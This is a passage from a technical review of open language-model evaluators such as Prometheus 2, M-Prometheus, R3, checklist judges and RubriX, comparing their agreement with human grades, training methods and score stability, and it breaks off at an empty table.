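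If so, the rise from 64.8% to 72.6% for Mistral 7B, and from 64.4% to 75.4% for Mixtral, comes from changing both the training and the method of testing. Ties account for part of the difference, because the procedure the paper describes counts a preference as correct only if the answer people preferred gets a higher score, so equal scores count as a mistake. A fair test of training on pairs uses the untrained models as the baseline, since they presumably compared the answers directly. Against that baseline, training on pairs added 8.5 points for Mistral 7B but only about one for Mixtral, which could already compare answers fairly well.

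### Does learning to compare help with scoring?

Kim and colleagues varied α to see how much each skill contributes. Scoring was best at 0.5, when both copies had equal weight. Comparing was best at 0.3, when the comparing copy had 70% of the weight. Each task therefore benefits from the other's training, and the team concludes that learning to compare helps scoring more than the reverse.

The results for Mistral 7B support this. Merging raised its scoring correlation by 0.085 over training on scoring only (or 0.071 with the lower FLASK figure), but raised its comparison accuracy by only 0.9 points over training on pairs only. The evidence from Mixtral is weaker. Its correlation rose by 0.045 and its accuracy by 3.8 points, and there is no obvious way to compare these gains. The team multiplies correlations by 100 when averaging them with accuracies, and on that scale the two gains are almost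 equal.

The benefit to scoring also appears only with merging. Joint training used the same pairs but made scoring worse than training on scoring alone, lowering it from 0.539 to 0.485 for Mistral 7B and from 0.625 to 0.595 for Mixtral. One possible reason is that the Preference Collection has twice as many examples as the Feedback Collection. If a jointly trained model sees all of the data, two thirds of its examples are comparisons, whereas a merge at 0.5 gives the two skills equal weight. This would also explain why joint training hurt scoring but left comparing about the same. Joint training on equal numbers of both kinds of example would test this.

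The gain in scoring from merging seems to come from combining the two formats, rather than from averaging, which might smooth out the individual errors of any two models. To check, the team trained pairs of Mistral models on the same format with different random seeds and merged each pair. Merging two scoring models lowered the average correlation from 0.539 to 0.517, and merging two comparing models lowered the average accuracy from 72.6% to 72.2%. The experiment is weaker evidence about comparing, because merging across formats barely improved that for Mistral 7B. Mixtral would have been a better test because its improvement was larger.

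The Prometheus 2 team says it can't fully explain why merging works. It tentatively suggests that scoring and comparing are similar enough for one set of parameters to handle both, but different enough that training on them together causes interference. This explanation fits the results but is hard to test without a way to measure how similar two tasks are. It also doesn't explain why interference would hurt scoring so much more than comparing.

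Prometheus 2 can give a score from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers, but it isn't built to use a ten-point scale, fill in a checklist or rank five answers at once. Kim and colleagues note that closed models can do such things from a well-written prompt, while training open models on one or two formats makes them less flexible. They suggest training a separate copy of the model for each extra format and merging it in, but they haven't tried this.

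### M-Prometheus: more languages and a newer base

Prometheus 2 trained only on English. M-Prometheus, its multilingual successor from 2025, is a family of three judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters that both score and compare. Pombal and colleagues changed the recipe in several ways:

- The models start from Qwen2.5-Instruct, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of Mistral's models.
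- Besides the two English collections, the training data has 10,000 scored answers and 10,000 pairs in each of French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, all written in those languages and not translated from English.
- Each new instruction gives five pairs instead of ten: the top answer against each of the others, and the 4 against the 2. Only one of the five pairs is one point apart, so wrong labels should be rarer.
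- Half of the new scoring examples have no reference answer, so the models also learn to manage without one.
- Another 80,000 examples teach the models to score translations from English into eight languages.

The rubrics and feedback stay in English because training on translated feedback gave poor results. The paper reports six training languages, but the translation examples add six more, including German, Russian and Japanese.

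The table compares each model with the Qwen model it started from. The figures for RewardBench, M-RewardBench and MM-Eval are accuracies at comparing answers. RewardBench is in English, M-RewardBench is a translation of it into 23 languages, and MM-Eval covers up to 18 languages, mostly with texts by native speakers. LitEval tests scoring. Judges grade translated passages from books without a reference, and the figure is the Kendall correlation with human rankings. The last column also depends on scoring, because the judge scores 30 answers from a small Qwen model and keeps the best. The figure is how often that answer should beat that model's original answer.

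| Judge | RewardBench | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | LitEval | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69.4% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 0.154 | 54.3% |
| M-Prometheus 3B | 70.3% | 68.3% | 63.8% | 0.408 | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.2% | 78.0% | 66.1% | 0.177 | 55.9% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 76.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 0.435 | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82.4% | 80.8% | 68.2% | 0.311 | 54.6% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.7% | 79.5% | 77.3% | 0.479 | 64.4% |
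| Prometheus 2 7B | 72.1% | 67.3% | 60.9% | 0.125 | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 85.8% | 71.9% | 0.394 | – |

Training improved scoring at every size. All three M-Prometheus models beat GPT-4o on LitEval, and even the smallest picks better answers from the 30 than the untrained 14B model does. Training had mixed effects on comparing. It helped on MM-Eval, where the 14B model also beat GPT-4o, but made the two larger models slightly worse on RewardBench and M-RewardBench. A team that already has a strong general model and only wants to compare answers may therefore gain little from training it as a specialised judge.

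The LitEval results partly reflect training on a similar task, since the translation examples include English to German and English to Chinese, two of LitEval's four language pairs. In a separate experiment, Pombal and colleagues added the translation examples to Prometheus 2's English data and trained Qwen2.5 7B on both. The model's LitEval correlation rose from 0.284 to 0.422. Its MM-Eval score also rose, from 64.6% to 67.5%, mostly because it got better at spotting answers that mix languages. Its win rate in the best-of-30 test fell slightly, from 61.4% to 59.7%.

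Adding texts written in three other languages raised that win rate to 68.7%, compared with 66.5% for texts translated into the same languages. Compared with English data alone, the texts written in those languages raised the LitEval correlation to 0.316, while the translated texts lowered it to 0.222.

The starting model mattered even more on the pairwise comparison tests. Trained on the same English data, a judge built on Mistral 7B scored 64.5% on M-RewardBench and one built on Qwen2.5 7B scored 78.2%. Most of that advantage predates the judge training, since Qwen2.5 7B scores 78.0% without it.

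These experiments also provide a rough independent check on whether merging helps. For simplicity, Pombal and colleagues trained the experimental models jointly on scores and pairs instead of merging. Their Mistral judge has the same starting model and English data as Prometheus 2 7B, but it did worse on all five tests. It trailed by 1.2 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on M-RewardBench and 6.6 on MM-Eval, and its LitEval correlation was 0.075, compared with 0.125 for Prometheus 2 7B. Merging may not account for the whole difference, because different teams trained the two models.

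## How do other open evaluator models apply a rubric?

Prometheus and its successors write feedback and then give the whole answer one score. Auto-J, GLIDER and Selene Mini work the same way but were trained on different data, and R3 reasons at greater length before it scores. Checklist judges instead answer several yes-or-no questions, and a program adds up the points. RubriX returns a probability for each level of the rubric without writing any text.

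### One score after written feedback

Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, can score single answers or compare pairs, but its prompt has no place for a user's rubric. Li and colleagues wrote 332 criteria for 58 scenarios, and GPT-4 used them to help judge 3,436 pairs and 960 single answers for the training data. When the team also put the criteria in Auto-J's own prompt, the model often just paraphrased them, so they left them out and Auto-J learned the criteria indirectly from GPT-4's judgments. It may consider tone when judging an email, but it was not trained to grade formality alone on a scale the user defines. Its developers report a Pearson correlation of 0.57 between its ratings and GPT-4's.

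GLIDER accepts custom criteria, on scales of 0 to 1, 1 to 3 or 1 to 5. Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues (2024) trained this 3.8B model for Patronus AI, starting from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The training data combined existing datasets with examples written by Llama 3.1 70B and covered 183 criteria in 685 domains, from finance to fashion. GLIDER gives its reasons, a score and a list of the words in the answer that most influenced the decision. For the casual request for Friday off, these words might be "Hey Sam", "stuff" and "Cheers".

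Training with these highlights raised GLIDER's correlation with human scores from 0.570 to 0.615 on FLASK and from 0.490 to 0.604 on BiGGen Bench, which has 765 items from 77 tasks and a separate rubric for each item. However, Llama produced the training highlights after the score was fixed. They are plausible evidence for the score, but may not show what led GLIDER to it.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes Selene Mini, an 8B evaluator that the company Atla built from Llama 3.1 8B with 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. For each example, a model wrote one critique that argued for the correct judgment and another that argued for a wrong one, such as a 4 for an answer that deserved a 2. Training then made Selene Mini more likely to produce the correct critique and less likely to produce the wrong one. In 23.7% of the wrong critiques, the text didn't match the score it was supposed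 to support, so Selene Mini may have learned partly to avoid incoherent critiques, which is easier than recognising a wrong score.

The table gives Pearson correlations as each developer reported them. The starting model is Phi-3.5-mini for GLIDER and Llama 3.1 8B for Selene Mini.

| | FLASK, GLIDER paper | FLASK, Selene Mini paper | BiGGen Bench, GLIDER paper | BiGGen Bench, Selene Mini paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
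| Starting model | 0.331 | 0.448 | 0.294 | 0.452 |
| New evaluator | 0.615 | 0.613 | 0.604 | 0.584 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.470 | 0.392 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.565 | 0.615 | 0.231 | 0.605 |

GLIDER and Selene Mini both improved a lot on their starting models and beat Prometheus 2 7B. But the baseline results in their two papers differ widely. On BiGGen Bench, the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini has a correlation of 0.231 in one paper and 0.605 in the other. Differences in the prompt, the choice of test items or the handling of badly formatted replies could explain this. The gap is much larger than any difference between GLIDER and Selene Mini, so these figures can't show which is better.

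### Long reasoning before the score

Like a reasoning model, an evaluator can write a long chain of thought before it answers. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of such evaluators, mostly with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each one accepts any rubric and can score an answer from 1 to 5, choose between two answers, or return true or false.

The R3 team drew 20,000 varied examples from a pool of over 4 million, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote rubrics for many of those that had none. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then reasoned to a verdict on each example without access to the correct one, and the team kept the 14,000 examples it got right. For a smaller set of about 4,000, they also removed every example that Qwen3 4B got right in all five attempts. R3's training texts are real attempts to find the score, unlike GPT-4's feedback in the Feedback Collection, but they exclude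 the cases that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong.

The table shows some of the developers' scoring results as Kendall correlations. The coherence and relevance figures are for summaries of news articles from the XSum dataset.

| Evaluator | Feedback Bench | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Selene Mini 8B | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.30 |
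| R3, from Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| R3, from Qwen3 14B | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Prometheus 2 leads only on Feedback Bench, its in-domain test. R3's training helped Qwen2.5 7B a lot but Qwen3 14B only a little, probably because Qwen3 can already reason at length. On one task, judging whether a summary was faithful to its article, the training lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 66.7% for Qwen3 4B, from 72.5% to 65.8% for Qwen3 8B, and from 70.2% to 68.5% for Qwen3 14B.

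The reasoning texts are the most valuable part of the training data. On RM-Bench, a test with pairs of answers, a version of R3 14B scored 83.5%. Trained without the reasoning texts, it scored 71.2%, well below the 81.5% that Qwen3 14B scores with no extra training. Removing the rubric lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

R3 learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Meta's J1 and the RM-R1 family used reinforcement learning, in which the judge tries an example several times and training makes the attempts that reach the correct verdict more likely. Nobody has to supply the reasoning, so the judge can develop its own. Anugraha and colleagues, who built R3, decided against this method partly because many of their tasks lack checkable answers. That reason seems weak, since every example in their data has a known score or verdict to check against. They also mention the amount of computing it requires,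 which is a better reason.

Two versions of R3 were trained from the same starting models as RM-R1, which allows a rough comparison. On RewardBench, both judges built on Qwen2.5 7B scored 85.2%, and with a 14B starting model RM-R1 led 88.9% to 88.1%. On RM-Bench, R3 led by 5.0 points at 7B and 0.9 points at 14B. R3's imitation training therefore did about as well as RM-R1's reinforcement learning, using 14,000 examples rather than roughly 100,000. But both benchmarks test how well a judge compares answers, and RM-R1 can't score a single answer, so the results don't show which method is better for scoring against a rubric.

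### Adding up a checklist

A checklist splits the rubric into items that an answer either meets or doesn't. If item *j* is worth *w*ⱼ points, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets the item and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

*ExecRubrics* (2026) uses a similar formula but divides only by the total positive points, so that items can also subtract points for mistakes.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), every rubric in one of the datasets has two mandatory items worth 3 points each and four quality items worth 1 point each. The table applies this form, with invented items and verdicts, to three drafts of the Friday email. Draft A is the casual one. Draft B reads "Dear Ms Lee, may I take this Friday off? Kind regards, Alex", and draft C adds that Alex has a family matter to deal with.

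| Item | Points | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for leave instead of announcing it | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Names the day | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Has a formal greeting | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids casual language | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Gives a reason | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Explains who will cover the work | 1 | no | no | no |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The scores are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. A judge with a five-point scale might well give drafts B and C a 4 each. The checklist separates them because it has 11 possible scores, from 0 to 10 points. If every score were equally likely, two answers would tie 20% of the time on the five-point scale but only 9% of the time on the checklist. Half points for partly met items would allow 21 possible scores.

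Judges don't use all the scores available to them. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that both a five-level scale and an ordinary yes-or-no checklist produced mostly the same three values, equivalent to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The paper's own method spread the scores more finely. It splits a reference answer into points, weights each point from 1 to 3, and gives half credit for partial coverage.

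Giving the judge a longer scale may not help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that models agreed best with people on the 0-to-5 scale. A checklist produces finer scores by adding up small decisions, so the judge never has to choose between, say, a 7 and an 8.

### What a checklist misses

Overlapping rubric items count the same flaw more than once. If draft B opened with "Hey Sam", it would lose one point for lacking a formal greeting and another for using casual language, twice what it would lose for failing to explain who will cover the work. A judge giving one overall score could treat both problems as a single flaw.

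Omissions from the rubric can matter more. An email that meets all six items and then complains at length about last year's pay rise still gets 10 out of 10, because no item covers complaints. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of gap from a flawed item, which an answer can satisfy without doing what the rubric's writer wanted. Draft A comes close to doing this when it earns a point for its reason, "Got some stuff to sort out".

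Adding up points also lets small strengths make up for a serious failure. An email that politely announces the absence instead of asking for leave, but meets every other item, gets 7 points. An email that asks for leave, names the day and meets only one of the four quality items gets the same score. CARE marks some items as vetoes, and an answer that fails any of them scores 0. It does this to stop a model in training from exploiting loopholes, but vetoes also suit other failures that should be decisive. However, they make the judge's mistakes more serious. If a judge wrongly fails a good answer on 5% of veto items, and its errors are independent, two vetoes would reduce the scores of nearly 10% of good answers to 0.

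### One item at a time

The judge can check all the items in one call or make a separate call for each. *SIGMA* (2026) gives the judge one item per call and instructs it to ignore every other quality of the answer. This keeps each verdict independent of how many other items the answer meets, so a polite greeting can't make the judge more likely to overlook a missing reason. The Friday email then takes six calls instead of one.

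*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, also checks each rubric item independently. Its judge is Qwen3.6-27B, a general open model, so applying a checklist doesn't necessarily require a specially trained evaluator.

Another design uses less compute by putting the whole list of rubric items into an ordinary scoring prompt. In the 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* (not the 2024 study of the same name), the judge reads all the items, without their weights, and gives a single rating from 1 to 5. The judge can allow for overlaps and trade-offs between items, but the scale is again coarse, and users can't see which items the answer failed.

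With any design, users need items that different judges would answer the same way. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) had models fill in checklists on the quality of research studies. When the total score included only items on which models and people had tended to agree, the models ranked the studies much as people did. With low-agreement items, some rank correlations were near zero or negative.

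The exact weights seem to matter less. When Yu and colleagues gave every item the same weight, the correlation with their reference rankings barely changed on the three tasks they tested: from 0.545 to 0.540 on financial questions, from 0.582 to 0.592 on meeting summaries, and from 0.338 to 0.333 on questions about several documents. Even random weights lowered the correlation by at most 0.04. Removing half credit lowered it more, by 0.03 to 0.09. Someone writing a checklist should probably make the items clear before deciding whether one deserves 2 points or 3.

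### Checklist or overall score?

Yu and colleagues compared several methods on ten tasks with long answers, such as summarising meetings and answering questions about contracts. Their weighted points ranked answers better than a five-level overall score on nine of the ten tasks. The ordinary checklist did worse than the five-level score on all ten, so splitting up the judgment is not enough to improve it. Much of the difference is probably because the weighted points came from a reference answer, while the checklist items came from the question alone. GPT-4o supplied both the scores and the rankings treated as correct, so the evidence is partly circular.

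*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test. One open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored answers in RewardBench v2, which tests whether a judge ranks good answers above bad ones. For the checklist score, GPT-5 wrote weighted items for each prompt and Qwen marked each item "yes", "part" or "no". For the overall score, Qwen rated the answer from 0 to 10 without a rubric. The combined score averages the two, and the last column also includes small programs that check exact requirements such as length.

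| Part of the test | Checklist | Overall score | Both | Both, with programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.4 | 76.8 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| Precise instructions | 54.4 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 71.0 |
| Mathematics | 84.8 | 84.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Safety | 84.1 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Staying on topic | 77.5 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| Several correct answers | 91.8 | 88.6 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Average | 77.0 | 80.0 | 84.7 | 85.1 |

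The overall score beat the checklist by three points on average, and by more than six on factuality, precise instructions and safety. Weng and colleagues suggest that scoring items separately fails to capture how the parts of an answer work together, especially when every candidate is good. An overall judgment can also penalise an error that no checklist item covers, which might explain the gap on factuality.

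Combining the two methods beat using either one alone on every part of the test, so each seems to catch problems the other misses. Some of the gain could also come from averaging any two judgments, which reduces noise and breaks ties. Averaging two overall scores from the same judge would show how much of the gain comes from this.

The full system averaged 85.1, the highest in the team's comparison. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, averaged 84.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5, although closed models have advanced since then. This result makes the system one of the strongest open ways of applying a rubric in 2026, even though its judge wasn't specially trained as an evaluator. The system used GPT-5, which isn't open, but replacing it with a large open Qwen model only lowered the average to 84.5.

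### Reading a probability instead of a verdict

A judge assigns a probability to "yes" and to "no" before it writes either word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the rubric item can count as 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 met instead of fully met. Xie and colleagues compared three ways of getting a verdict from the same small Qwen3 models: reading the word they write, comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched GPT-4o's, weighted by points.

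| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.8% | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 90.7% | 91.4% |

The smaller model evidently encodes much more information about the answer than appears in its written verdicts. But of the three methods, only the classifier had learned from GPT-4o's labels. When the team fine-tuned the 1.7B model on such labels too, its written verdicts reached 90.2%, better than the classifier. On a second dataset, of science questions, the classifier still did better than the fine-tuned model. GPT-4o's labels agreed with a human check on 90.9% of the weighted points, and most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity.

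### RubriX: matching an answer to a level

*RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) extends this idea to rubrics with any number of levels. It starts from Qwen3-8B but uses it as an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. One embedding represents the prompt, the answer and the criterion together, and each level description gets its own. Two small networks then map the answer and the levels into a shared space, where an answer should lie close to its correct level.

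The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. RubriX multiplies each cosine by 100 and converts the results into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(100 cos *k*) / Σⱼ exp(100 cos *j*)

Here cos *k* is the cosine between the answer and level *k*. Suppose the casual email has cosines of 0.50, 0.53, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.45 with levels 1 to 5. The probabilities are then about 3%, 70%, 26%, 1% and 0%, so the most likely score is 2. Multiplying the cosines by 100 turns small differences between them into large differences in probability. The average score, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.25. Comparing averages can separate answers that share the same most likely level.

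RubriX adds a second penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted and correct levels, because ordinary training would treat a 3 and a 5 as equally wrong when the correct level is 2. The penalty is the average squared difference between the predicted and correct probabilities that the score is at most 1, at most 2, and so on. When the correct level is 2, putting all the probability on level 3 gives a penalty of 1/4, and putting it all on level 5 gives 3/4.

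The training set has 34,261 examples and 2,284 criteria. About two thirds of the examples come from the Feedback Collection, and 8,039 come from a private dataset. For the private data, a model wrote answers to match intended levels, as GPT-4 had done for Prometheus. But the developers kept an answer only if a separate grader independently gave it the intended level. They also limited the public data to 25 examples per criterion, so that a few common criteria wouldn't dominate. Training took 2.8 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

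On 6,749 test judgments, RubriX chose exactly the right level 75.4% of the time. The figure was 57.1% for Jev, a closed commercial model that also returns a probability for each level, and 49.8% for Qwen3-8B without extra training. None of the test criteria appeared in the training data, so RubriX's result doesn't show that 25 examples are enough to teach it a new criterion. The result does depend on familiar material, since about 74% of the test judgments come from the Feedback Collection, whose made-to-order answers Prometheus also graded unusually well.

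Jev was more accurate on six of the eight human-labeled test sets, by 1.7 to 14.1 points. The next table gives the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of answers to the same prompt and the human ranking. Like all of RubriX's results, these figures come from its developers.

| Test | RubriX | Jev | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.483 | 0.541 | 0.428 |
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.515 | 0.601 | 0.485 |
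| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 0.320 | 0.441 | 0.273 |
| Varied tasks (BiGGen Bench) | 0.434 | 0.526 | 0.527 |
| Legal answers (JudgmentBench) | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.002 |

RubriX usually beats its base model, but by far less than on the first test, and it does worse than the base model on BiGGen Bench. Paramasivam and Rajkumar therefore recommend RubriX to users who can fine-tune it on rubrics like their own, and a general judge such as Jev for unfamiliar rubrics.

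RubriX's clearest advantage is speed. It encodes the answer and the level descriptions separately, so it can store the level embeddings and score each new answer in about 28 milliseconds, however long the rubric is. With five levels of 3,000 tokens each, Jev took 211 milliseconds and Qwen3-8B took 516. But because RubriX never processes the answer and the levels together, it is hard for it to verify a specific fact that the rubric requires. It also gives no reasons for its scores, so users can't inspect feedback when they doubt one.

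## How closely do the scores match human grades?

The first Prometheus paper reports a correlation of 0.897 with human graders on only 45 answers, slightly above GPT-4's 0.882. On FLASK, a much larger test with human grades, Prometheus 13B's correlation is 0.449 and GPT-4's is 0.679. The 0.897 figure therefore greatly overstates how closely Prometheus usually matches human graders.

### The 45 answers behind the 0.897

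Kim and colleagues drew the 45 answers at random from Feedback Bench, Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, each with its own rubric. They left out coding and maths questions, on which they acknowledge GPT-4 is hard to beat. Scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model at the time, had a correlation of 0.392 with the human grades.

A correlation based on 45 answers is imprecise. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation *r* to

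*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* answers. For Prometheus, *z* is 1.457 and the 95% margin is 1.96/√42, or 0.302. Converting the two ends of that range back to correlations gives an interval from about 0.82 to 0.94. For GPT-4, the interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.93.

The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the study can't show which model is better. A paired test would be more sensitive, because both models graded the same answers, but it would probably still fail to detect a difference of 0.015. The study shows that both are better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose interval runs from 0.11 to 0.61.

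The annotators also preferred Prometheus's written feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of a real preference because only three of the nine annotators compared these two models, giving at most 135 votes and a margin of error of at least eight points.

### A larger test with human grades

FLASK has 200 prompts and about 2,000 answers, with human grades. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each evaluator's scores and those grades, as reported in the 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues. Every evaluator received a reference answer.

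| Evaluator | Correlation with humans on FLASK |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 0.377 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, untrained | 0.420 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.449 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.450 |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.473 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.679 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in human grades that a straight-line fit to the evaluator's scores accounts for. For Prometheus, that share is about 80% in the 45-answer study but only 20% on FLASK, where the larger Prometheus 2 model reaches 31%.

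FLASK seems harder for every evaluator, since GPT-4's correlation is also 0.2 lower there. One likely reason is that FLASK's answers, which come from real chatbots, vary less in quality. Some of the 45 answers came from Feedback Bench, where GPT-4 deliberately wrote answers ranging from terrible to excellent, and answers that differ a lot are easier to rank. FLASK also has rubrics for logical correctness and efficiency, which the 45-answer study probably tested less because it left out coding and maths.

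Prometheus's correlation with human grades was 0.45 lower on FLASK than in the smaller study of 45 answers, a drop more than twice as large as GPT-4's. Prometheus had been trained on answers like those in Feedback Bench, which probably helped it in the smaller study. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was far behind Prometheus on the 45 answers, matched it on FLASK.

Prometheus 2 is clearly better than its predecessor. Training raised the correlation by 0.168 for Mistral 7B and by 0.135 for Mixtral. The larger version is close to Claude 3 Opus, although Claude was a general model without specific training in this kind of grading. The gap to GPT-4 is similar on BiGGen Bench, where the two Prometheus 2 models reach correlations of 0.455 and 0.472 on 2,840 human grades, compared with 0.599 for GPT-4.

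### Did Prometheus 2 halve the gap to GPT-4?

Kim and colleagues say that the larger Prometheus 2 model halved the gap to GPT-4 on FLASK. Their baseline is Prometheus 13B, whose 0.449 is 0.230 below GPT-4. The larger Prometheus 2 model is 0.124 below, so it closed 46% of the gap.

However, Auto-J had the highest correlation of the earlier open evaluators in the comparison, at 0.473. Measured from Auto-J's score, the gap was 0.206, and Prometheus 2 closed 40% of it, or 36% using Spearman's rank correlation and 37% using Kendall's. This is substantial progress, but Prometheus 2 halved the gap only when measured from the first Prometheus.

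The paper also overstates Prometheus 2's lead in agreement with closed models. It says that Prometheus 2's correlations are at least 0.2 higher than those of Prometheus and Auto-J across benchmarks. But on Vicuna Bench, the larger Prometheus 2 model's correlation with Claude 3 Opus is 0.635, only 0.101 above Prometheus 13B's. On MT-Bench, the smaller Prometheus 2 model leads Prometheus 13B by only 0.040.

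### Why the Feedback Bench figures are so high

On Feedback Bench, the two Prometheus 2 models reach 0.882 and 0.898, compared with 0.753 for GPT-4 and 0.788 for Claude 3 Opus. These are in-domain results, measured against GPT-4's intended scores, so they don't measure how well Prometheus 2 agrees with people.

An experiment by Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, suggests that the test requires little general ability. They trained DeBERTa, a language model about 20 times smaller than a 7B model, on Prometheus's data. DeBERTa predicts only a score, without written feedback, but it reached 0.835 on test items with familiar rubrics and 0.813 on items with new ones. The released Prometheus 13B reached 0.864 and 0.869.

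Huang and colleagues also trained a 7B chat model, Vicuna, on the same data. Its scores correlated at 0.954 with DeBERTa's but only 0.630 with GPT-4's. The two trained models, though very different, had evidently learned the same patterns from the data, and GPT-4 judged the answers differently.

Prometheus performs as well on Feedback Bench's new rubrics as on the familiar ones. But GPT-4 wrote the answers for both, and the results on FLASK suggest that a new kind of answer reduces Prometheus's performance more than a new rubric does.

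### How stable are the scores?

To measure how much scores change from one run to the next, Kim and colleagues had each evaluator score the same answers three times at a temperature of 1.0. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

In a common version, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the set. An alpha of 1 means the runs agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

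Suppose an evaluator scores two drafts of the Friday email three times each, giving one draft 2, 2 and 3 and the other 4, 4 and 5. The average squared difference between pairs of scores is 0.67 within each draft and 2.93 across all six scores, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/2.93, or 0.77. Alpha is well below 1 even though the evaluator never changes its score for a draft by more than a point and always ranks the drafts correctly.

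| Evaluator | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, untrained | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

For the two Prometheus 2 models, training raised alpha by less than 0.1 on every test. On MT-Bench and FLASK, starting from Mixtral instead of the smaller Mistral 7B made more difference than training did. The first Prometheus gained more from training, between 0.16 and 0.37, but its starting model, Llama-2-Chat 13B, was very unstable, with alphas of 0.20 to 0.40. The smaller Prometheus 2 model is unstable enough that users should average several runs before relying on its score for a single answer, as the paper does for its own scoring results.

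Stable scores can still be wrong. Claude 3 Opus was more stable than GPT-4 on all three tests but agreed less with people on FLASK. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a more extreme case with two general-purpose open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model scored the same 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people also graded those answers.

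Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average human grade were only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama's scores were also too high by an average of 23 points, and Qwen's by 9.5. Disagreement among the human graders can't explain this, because their grades had an unusually high average correlation of 0.967 with each other. All the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the judges might do better on answers from modern chatbots.

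### Trained judges on unfamiliar tasks

Huang and colleagues tested four trained judges from 2023 (Prometheus, Auto-J, JudgeLM and PandaLM) on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only to compare answers, and their correlations on Prometheus's scoring test were around 0.4. Prometheus, which was trained only to score answers, was right 25% of the time on JudgeLM's test and 29% on PandaLM's when it compared answers directly. Scoring the answers separately raised its accuracy to 54% and 45%, still far below GPT-4's 84% and 76%.

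The results on tests of specific qualities are more worrying than a failure in a format the judge never learned, because Prometheus was built to grade by a user's own criterion. The judge must detect made-up information in HaluEval and toxic messages in ToxicChat. The team chose a cut-off to turn Prometheus 7B's scores into yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows accuracy with a prompt adapted to each task and with the original prompt.

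| Test | Prometheus 7B, adapted prompt | Prometheus 7B, original prompt | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
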